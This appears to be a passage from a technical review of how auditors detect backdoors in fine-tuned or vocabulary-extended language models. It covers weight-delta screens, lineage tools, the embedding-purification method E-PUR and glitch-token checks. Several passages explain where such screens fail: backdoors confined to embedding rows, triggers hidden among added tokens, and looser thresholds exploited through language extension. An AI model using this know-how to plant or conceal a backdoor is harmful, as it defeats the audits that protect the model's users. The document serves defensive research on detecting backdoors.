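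This supports the assumption behind token matching, at least on average. The inherited body worked with the old vectors, and training from zero brought the new rows for shared tokens into a related arrangement. But *c* reached only 36% of its maximum, so the rows were still far from equal. An auditor who subtracted them would probably find a very large delta, even though every string matched and the ancestry was certain. Training longer might have brought the rows closer, since the learning rate was falling to zero by the end.

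A lineage test does not measure the size of a delta, so it can confirm that the auditor has found a relative of the derivative while missing damage that makes the model useless. Zhang and Goldstein added random noise as large as the embedding matrix to Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which would give a delta of 100% of the base norm. The value of *c* remained at 99.8% of its maximum, but the model's score on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell from 50.4% to 27.1%, close to guessing.

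On LeaFBench, a benchmark of related and unrelated models, the method classified every pair correctly, while the four competing methods scored between 81.2% and 99.6%. However, the method can't identify the closest of several related models, which an auditor needs to know before choosing which weights to subtract.

### Comparing relations among tokens

Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit*, an open-source lineage tool released in April 2026, avoids comparing embedding rows directly between models. Its documentation describes a signal that computes the cosine between every pair of anchor-token rows within each model, then correlates the two sets of cosines. Using the four shared tokens above as anchors gives six cosines per model. Training "fish" changes the three that involve it by about 0.003 each, so the correlation stays above 0.999. Rotating all the rows together would not change any of the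 cosines.

A second embedding signal compares histograms of row lengths. The order of the rows does not affect it, but added rows can still distort it. In the earlier example of an extended vocabulary, 16,000 untrained copies of a short mean row would put a third of all rows in a single bar of the histogram.

The kit combines these with three other weight signals in a weighted average. If it can't compute one, for instance because the models have different numbers of layers, it leaves that signal out and rescales the remaining weights. With *A* as the set of available signals, *s*ᵢ as their scores and *w*ᵢ as their weights, the result is

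$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_{i\in A}w_i s_i}{\sum_{i\in A}w_i}$$

If all five signals have equal weights and four score 0.9, leaving out the fifth gives an average of 0.9, which the kit labels a high-confidence match. Treating the fifth as zero gives 0.72, only a weak match. Missing deltas should also be left out rather than treated as zero, but the auditor needs to see what is missing.

Cisco tested the kit on 111 pairs of models, 55 related and 56 unrelated, including models that had continued pretraining with an extended vocabulary. It reports four errors, all after extreme changes such as shrinking a 12-layer model to four layers or completely rebuilding a vocabulary for a specialised field. Cisco's results are probably somewhat optimistic, because it set the signal weights using a 111-pair benchmark that appears to be the same one. They also measure how well the kit detects ancestry, not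 harm, since a correct lineage test should call even a backdoored fine-tune related to its base.

Cisco's toolkit computes how much two vocabularies overlap but doesn't use the result to decide whether the models are related. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) gives the example of StableLM and Pythia, which share a tokenizer but have no common weights. Token matching would pair nearly all of their used rows, and wherever the matrices had the same width, subtraction would produce a delta that looked valid but was meaningless. Related models can also have different vocabularies. Cisco counts a model with a modified vocabulary as a descendant if it inherited trained weights, and lists tokenizer substitution among the ways to hide a parent. An auditor should therefore establish ancestry from the weights before interpreting a matched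 delta.

### Finding the parent without the vocabulary matrices

Once an auditor has a group of related models, the next task is to find out which is the parent. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, do this with a third model from the same family, the witness. For a starting model *A*, a second model *B* and a witness *W*, they compute the cosine between the two weight differences:

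$$\text{overlap}(A;B,W)=\frac{\langle B-A,\;W-A\rangle}{\lVert B-A\rVert\,\lVert W-A\rVert}$$

In a two-dimensional example, the parent is at (0, 0) and its children are at (1, 0) and (0, 1). From the parent, the directions to the two children are at right angles, so the overlap is 0. From the child at (1, 0), the direction to the parent is (−1, 0) and the direction to the other child is (−1, 1), so the overlap is 0.71. The model with the lower overlap is probably the parent.

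Li and colleagues leave out the embedding matrix, the output matrix and the normalisation weights because they want update directions that are shared across layers. Vocabulary changes therefore can't misalign the comparison, as with the screens that use only the body, but the remaining matrices still have to correspond position by position. With one witness per decision, the method identified the parent correctly in 95.3% of decisions on 176 language models from 16 families.

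Two of its errors involve BgGPT and MamayLM, Bulgarian and Ukrainian versions of Google's Gemma-3-4B-it from INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia. The cosine between their deltas is 0.58, whereas the median for the Gemma family is 0.0002. They are so similar that the test wrongly identified each as the parent when it used the other as the witness. The study doesn't explain the similarity, but a shared training recipe and related languages are likely reasons. This matters for calibration because two harmless models can both change in a direction that would look unusual among ordinary fine-tunes of the same base.

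### Choosing a matched reference set

A clean reference set should include harmless derivatives with a similar vocabulary change. For a model with 16,000 added Thai tokens, the best references would have the same base, about as many added tokens for Thai or a related language, similar starting values for those tokens, and the same parts trained for about as long. Per-token standardisation and rescaling, which Khilar used on ordinary fine-tunes, can then use means and spreads that include the effects of learning a language.

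The auditor should calibrate each group of rows separately. The shared rows and the body have direct counterparts in every reference, but added rows don't, because two Thai extensions may contain different tokens. For tokens that only the suspect added, the auditor can compare overall features such as the distribution of row lengths, but can't tell what is normal for a particular token.

The INSAIT models give an idea of how much a good reference can explain. If an auditor subtracts the best-fitting multiple of one model's delta from the other's, a cosine of 0.584 means that

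$$1-0.584^2\approx0.66$$

of the squared norm remains, or 81% of the norm. A typical pair from the Gemma family, with a cosine of 0.0002, would leave practically everything. Even a closely related reference therefore explains only part of the delta, and the auditor needs several to learn how much the rest normally varies.

The number of references limits how low the false-positive rate can go. If the auditor flags any model that scores higher than all *m* references, the argument used earlier for Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor gives a false-positive rate of 1/(*m* + 1) for harmless suspects from the same population. That rate is 17% with five references, and reaching 1% takes 99. AdaptiVocab trains for four hours on one GPU, so 99 references would take about 16 days of GPU time. Nobody will train 99 references for a routine audit of an extension like Liquid AI's, which uses hundreds of billions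 of training tokens.

Public models are cheaper, but they may not be independent. In the family based on Qwen2.5-0.5B, Li and colleagues found three preference-tuned models from different publishers whose deltas had cosine similarities of at least 0.9999 with one another. An auditor who counted them as three separate references would underestimate how much harmless models vary. Public models may also contain backdoors, so the auditor has to know how the developers trained them or test their behaviour before using them.

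A separate standard for extended models can also help an attacker. If the references for Thai adaptation vary widely, the threshold rises, and an attacker could add Thai tokens to a backdoored model so that it is judged by the looser threshold. The only way for an auditor to find out how much this helps an attacker is to plant backdoors in extended models and run the screen on them.

### An experiment to measure false positives

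The false-positive rates published for the screens described earlier don't show how much matching helps. An experiment on a small open model such as SmolLM2-360M could measure this directly. It would need five groups of harmless derivatives:

| Harmless derivatives | What the group measures |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tunes | The screen's usual false-positive rate |
| The same fine-tunes, with all tokens renumbered by a program | Bookkeeping differences alone |
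| Fine-tunes with three added chat markers | A small extension |
| Models with 16,000 added Thai tokens, trained on Thai text | A large extension |
| Models trained on the same Thai text with the old vocabulary | Language training without new tokens |

The researchers would score every model in three ways. The first subtracts rows by number and compares the result with ordinary fine-tunes. The second matches tokens before subtracting and uses the same reference models. The third also matches tokens first, but uses reference models with the same kind of vocabulary change. In the row-number version, the researchers would cut or pad mismatched matrices by a fixed rule. They would choose the screen and its target false-positive rate in advance, and set each threshold on models that they don't use in the test.

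The renumbered group tests the matching program, because its matched deltas must equal those of the original fine-tunes exactly, and any difference is a programming error. The Thai models are more informative. Matching should remove any false positives caused by misaligned rows, but many of these models will probably still look abnormal beside ordinary fine-tunes. If the matched references then lower the false positive rate, the false positives that remained after matching came from harmless training. Comparing the two Thai groups would show how much of that effect depends on the new tokens.

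Each group would need about 60 models. A screen that wrongly flags 5% of harmless models would flag none of 60 only 4.6% of the time, so zero flags would be reasonable evidence that the true rate is below 5%. Because every model gets all three scores, the researchers can also count how many verdicts change. If matching clears ten models and newly flags none, chance is an unlikely explanation, since the probability of all ten changes going that way would be 1 in 1,024 if both directions were equally likely.

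Each harmless model should also have a backdoored twin, trained with the same recipe plus a small number of poisoned examples. Otherwise, a screen that never flagged anything would score perfectly. The share of poisoned examples should be well below the share in Petrowitsch and colleagues' tests, and the triggers should include old tokens as well as added ones. For each of the three scoring methods, the researchers would report how many backdoored twins the screen catches and how many harmless models it flags.

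Row matching has no effect on a screen that uses only the transformer body's weights. The experiment would still be worth running on such a screen, because the Thai models would show how often it wrongly flags language training as a backdoor and whether matched references reduce that error.

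## Whether a screen should leave out the vocabulary matrices

An auditor can avoid most of these complications by comparing only the transformer body. The vocabulary matrices change a great deal for harmless reasons, so including them causes false alarms. Leaving them out is reasonable for many derivatives, because harmful training also changes the body and the screen will still detect it there. However, the screen will miss a harmful change that is only in the vocabulary matrices.

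### How much these matrices vary for harmless reasons

A language extension or a renumbered vocabulary can give the vocabulary matrices a delta hundreds of times larger than an ordinary fine-tune does. But when a derivative keeps its base's vocabulary, they may hardly change. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) compared the output matrices of two base models with those of their instruction-tuned versions by listing the 20 highest-scoring tokens for each of a matrix's 30 strongest singular directions. The lists stayed the same in Gemma-2-2B, but in Qwen2.5-1.5B several changed from punctuation and brackets to words in Turkish, Korean and English.

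Miyashita concludes that post-training restructured Qwen's output matrix, but the comparison may exaggerate the change. Each direction's sign is arbitrary, and the published code lists only the tokens at the positive end. If the sign flipped between the two versions, the lists would come from opposite ends of the same direction. Qwen's second to twentieth singular values are also close together, between 22.9 and 14.3, and a small change to a matrix can mix directions whose singular values are nearly equal. The Gemma result is harder to dismiss, although a change to one rare token's row would hardly affect the 30 strongest directions.

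Harmless variation is a good reason to keep the vocabulary delta separate from the body's delta, but a weaker reason to skip checking it row by row. In the earlier example of 32,000 rows of norm 1, suppose an ordinary fine-tune moves each row by 0.001, for a total delta of 0.179. If a backdoor moves one row by 0.1, the total rises to 0.205, which a slightly higher learning rate could also explain. A row-by-row check would show that this row moved 100 times as far as any other.

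### Whether harmful training always changes the body

Khilar's body scan shows that ordinary backdoors can leave traces in the body. However, Khilar froze the embeddings to remove the signal that earlier methods had found in them, so training could put the backdoor only in the body. The result therefore can't show how much of the backdoor would have ended up there if the embedding rows had been free to change.

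Body-only methods also give less consistent results for changes other than backdoors. Zhong and Raghunathan tested their monitor on three models trained to forget certain material, and it flagged between 36% and 95% of questions about that material, depending on the model.

*Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (Imu, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) uses added tokens, and one published attack that Khilar cites changes only embedding rows. When only embedding rows change, the body delta is exactly zero, so no analysis of the body can detect the attack.

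### What Fine-mixing and E-PUR found in the embedding rows

In *Fine-mixing*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022) trained backdoored versions of BERT, an older language model, on tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive, then used the public base weights to repair them. Fine-mixing resets a random share of the backdoored model's weights to their base values, then trains the mixture briefly on a small clean dataset, often only 64 examples. Rare trigger words seldom occur in so few examples, so this training hardly changes their embedding rows. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a step for those rows, Embedding Purification (E-PUR).

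E-PUR gives each word *k* a score based on the shift δₖ of its embedding row from the base and on the word's frequency *f*ₖ in ordinary text:

$$\text{score}(k)=\frac{\lVert\delta_k\rVert}{\log\max(f_k,\,20)}$$

It then resets the 200 highest-scoring rows to their base values. The logarithm comes from treating training as a random walk in which a row takes a step each time its word occurs and its distance from the start grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. The rows of common words should therefore move farther than those of rare words, and dividing by the logarithm corrects for this. A trigger word is rare in ordinary text but frequent in the poisoned training data, so its row moves farther than its frequency in ordinary text would predict.

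In the published example, a BERT model trained on film reviews, the trigger word scored 0.4353 and all other words scored below 0.1. The gap is wide, but it comes from one trigger word in one model, and the attackers used a poisoning ratio of one half.

Zhang and colleagues also combined E-PUR with Fine-pruning, an older repair that sets some weights to zero before retraining. On the film-review task, all seven backdoors still worked every time after Fine-pruning alone. Adding E-PUR reduced the average success rate to 62%. The whole improvement came from the three attacks that had directly manipulated the trigger word's embedding row. Their average success rate fell to about 11%. The other four backdoors still worked every time, so the body must have held enough of them to survive. This supports reading the body, but it also shows that a screen that reads only the body can miss the most important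 part of a backdoor.

E-PUR's score assumes that every word except the trigger occurs in the training data at roughly its usual frequency. Adapting a model to a language or a chat format breaks that assumption. In the invented example below, each row moves by 0.05 times the natural logarithm of its token's count in the training data. The auditor counts word frequencies in mostly English text, and the base vocabulary already contains all four tokens.

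| Token | Occurrences in ordinary text | Occurrences in training | Shift | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "film" | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Thai word | under 20 | 10,000 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Chat marker | under 20 | 200,000 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Trigger word | under 20 | 5,000 | 0.43 | 0.14 |

The trigger ranks below two harmless tokens, the Thai word and the chat marker. The Thai word's score would fall to 0.05 if the auditor counted it in a Thai corpus where it occurs 10,000 times. A different corpus wouldn't fix the chat marker's score, because ordinary text in any language contains almost no chat markers. The real trigger scored much higher than the one in this example, perhaps because training pushed its row in a consistent direction instead of at random, but training probably pushes a chat marker's row consistently too.

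E-PUR also resets 200 rows whether or not the model has a backdoor. That is acceptable for a repair, since Zhang and colleagues found little loss of accuracy until they reset more than 1,000 rows. But the method does not classify models as clean or backdoored, so it has no false-positive rate. The link with word frequency may not hold in a text-generating model with tied embeddings, because every training step moves every row.

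Later methods improved the repair of backdoored models more than the detection of backdoors. *Diffusion Theory as a Scalpel* (2023) reports that Fine-purifying, a successor to Fine-mixing, reduced the average success rate of backdoors to 23.6%, compared with 36.5% for Fine-mixing. It also reports a rate of 38.1% when weights were selected by the squared size of their delta, so size alone was no better a guide than Fine-mixing's random choice. Khilar writes that Backdoor Token Unlearning, another successor, builds on measuring embedding shifts but needs the poisoned training data, which an outside auditor rarely has.

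E-PUR and Khilar's body scan suit different derivatives. E-PUR has no signal when the developer froze the embedding matrix, while Khilar tested the body scan only on models with that matrix frozen.

### Separate scores for shared rows, added rows and the body

An auditor can keep the vocabulary matrices in the screen but score them separately from the body. After matching tokens, the screen gives one score to the body, one to the shared rows and one to the added rows. Separate scores keep 16,000 new Thai rows from hiding a small change in the body, and they show the auditor which part of the model caused an alarm.

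For the shared rows, a set of clean reference models is a better standard than word frequency. If the set includes models trained with the same chat format, it shows how far a chat marker's row normally moves, which can't be learned from word counts in ordinary text. The score should also depend on the most unusual rows rather than the average row, because a trigger may affect only one.

Three separate scores give a harmless model three chances to cause a false alarm. If each has a false-positive rate of 1%, the total can reach 3%. To keep the total at 1%, each score needs a rate of about 0.33%, which takes 299 reference models under the rule in the previous section, compared with 99 for a single score. If only the body and the shared rows can cause an alarm, and the added rows are used to list tokens for inspection, guaranteeing a total of 1% still takes 199 references.

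Leaving out the vocabulary matrices is clearly safe when the derivative has the same tokenizer as its base and both matrices are bit-for-bit identical to the base's, because they then contain no change to miss. An auditor can check this with little computation before deciding what else to read.

### What an auditor can check in an added row

The values in an added row are evidence of how much training the row received. Much of the relevant research concerns under-trained tokens, also called glitch tokens, which rarely or never appeared in a model's training data. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "fortawesome", a single token whose text refers to an icon library. When asked about it, a model described a game about building forts, but it answered correctly when a space split the name into two familiar words.

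Five checks can be made without running the derivative:

- The length of the row, which Land and Bartolo use as a sign of neglect in untied models. In OLMo v1.7, length tracked the number of times a token had occurred across ten orders of magnitude. The sign depends on the training recipe, however. The first OLMo used no weight decay, so they had to use its output rows instead.
- The distance from the likely starting value. A distance near zero suggests that the row has hardly trained.
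- Near-duplicates among the other added rows, which suggest untrained rows with a common starting value.
- The closest old tokens. A trained row for a Thai word might be close to words with a related meaning. If it is close only to its own old pieces, that may just reflect the starting value.
- Documentation. The model card, tokenizer configuration or conversation template may explain what the token is for.

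In an untied model, the auditor should check a token's embedding row and output row separately. A token that appears in the training inputs but is never a prediction target can have a well-trained embedding row and an output row that looks unused.

Land and Bartolo also test whether tokenizing ordinary text can produce a given token. They convert the token's ID to text and tokenize that text again. If they don't get the same ID back, the token is unreachable. In Cohere's Command R models, more than 1,400 emoji tokens failed this test. Software can still insert an unreachable token by its ID, so the auditor should check the conversation template and any code published with the model.

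Miyashita proposes a newer score that needs only the output matrix. If σₖ is the matrix's *k*-th singular value and *a*ᵥₖ is token *v*'s entry in the corresponding left singular vector, the score is

$$\mathrm{WPS}(v)=\sum_{k=1}^{d}\sigma_k\,|a_{vk}|$$

The products σₖ*a*ᵥₖ are the coordinates of the token's output row after a rotation. The score is the sum of their absolute values, so it lies between the row's length and √*d* times that length. It is therefore largely another measure of length, so a low score adds little to the first check.

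Miyashita treats tokens that score more than two standard deviations below the mean as suspicious, which selects 2.2 to 4.9% of the vocabulary in three models. The lowest-scoring tokens in GPT-OSS-120B were reserved tokens, while those in Qwen2.5-1.5B included the Thai words for "that", "have" and "all". Miyashita acknowledges that the score can't distinguish a harmless rare token from a problematic one, and has not yet tested it against a list of known glitch tokens.

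### Three hard cases

The next table gives the likely results for three harmless added tokens, based on how their rows are initialized and trained. Results for a particular model may differ.

| Check | Heavily trained chat marker | Unused reserved token | Rare word in a new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ordinary or long | Close to its starting length | Often short |
| Distance from starting value | Large | Very small | Small |
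| Near-duplicates | Few | Many other reserved tokens | Other rare words, if all started at the mean |
| Closest old tokens | Often no clear meaning | Other unused tokens | Often the word's own pieces |
| Documentation | The conversation template contains it | A placeholder name | A general description of the language extension |

Of the three, the chat marker looks most like a trigger because it is rare in ordinary text but frequent in training, and it strongly affects what the model does next. It may also stand out among similar tokens. In Jamba, a model from AI21, Land and Bartolo found 1,542 untrained special tokens and only one trained one, the start-of-text marker. That marker had clearly occurred in training, yet the model never gave it a probability above about 10⁻⁸, even when prompted to repeat it. The model had probably learned to process the marker only as input.

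Documentation can explain why a chat marker's row moved so far, but it can't rule out that training attached a second, undocumented behaviour to the same marker. Land and Bartolo give no figure for how far such a row normally moves, so the auditor has to measure this in reference models with a similar chat format.

An unused reserved token is an outlier in the opposite direction, because it has hardly moved. A reserved token that has moved away from the others deserves more attention, since someone may have given it a purpose without renaming it. The movement can also be accidental. Land and Bartolo often found signs of training in tokens they expected to be unused, such as the one that marks a hidden word. They suggest that code and guides about language models contain this marker as plain text, which some tokenizers convert into the real token.

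A rare token can look strange even to someone who reads the language. Rakuten 7B, whose vocabulary was extended for Japanese, contains the token 稲田大学, which is the name of Waseda University (早稲田大学) without its first character. The fragment is left over from an intermediate merge and rarely appears by itself. An auditor would find a poorly trained row for a string that isn't a proper word, although nobody put it there on purpose.

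Rakuten's added tokens also form a separate cluster when Land and Bartolo plot their indicators, so comparing them with the old tokens could make the entire extension look abnormal. The auditor should compare an added word with other words added for the same language, and special tokens with other special tokens.

### Why an outlier needs inspection

Unusual tokens are common in ordinary models. Land and Bartolo found severely under-trained tokens in every model they tested, usually 0.1 to 1% of the vocabulary. Tang and colleagues used a broader test, in which a model had to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters. Llama-3.1-8B failed at least one of these tasks on 17.2% of tokens, and Qwen3.8-27B did on 11.9%. These figures are higher partly because the test is stricter, since a model can use a word correctly and still miscount its letters.

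Repairs can also create outliers. Tang and colleagues describe GlitchEdit, an earlier method that fixes glitch tokens by editing their embedding rows. A developer who used it would make large changes to selected rows and possibly none to the body. A score for shared rows might flag every edited row, even though the edits had made the model more reliable.

False alarms are an even greater problem for single tokens than for whole models. Suppose an extension adds 16,000 tokens, one of which is a trigger, and a check flags the trigger and 1% of the others. Each of the 161 flagged tokens then has a 0.6% chance of being the trigger. In an extension without a backdoor, the check would flag almost as many tokens, all of them harmless. Flagging no tokens would not rule out a backdoor either, because a trigger made of several ordinary words may leave no single row that stands out.

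Miyashita cites a practitioner's estimate that reading the names on such a list goes at ten tokens a second, so 161 names take about 16 seconds. Finding out what the tokens do takes longer. The auditor can look for a documented purpose, compare each row with similar rows in reference models, and check whether the body has also changed in a way that affects the token. If a token remains unexplained, the next step is to run the derivative in isolation, on the same prompts with and without the token, and see whether its behaviour changes.
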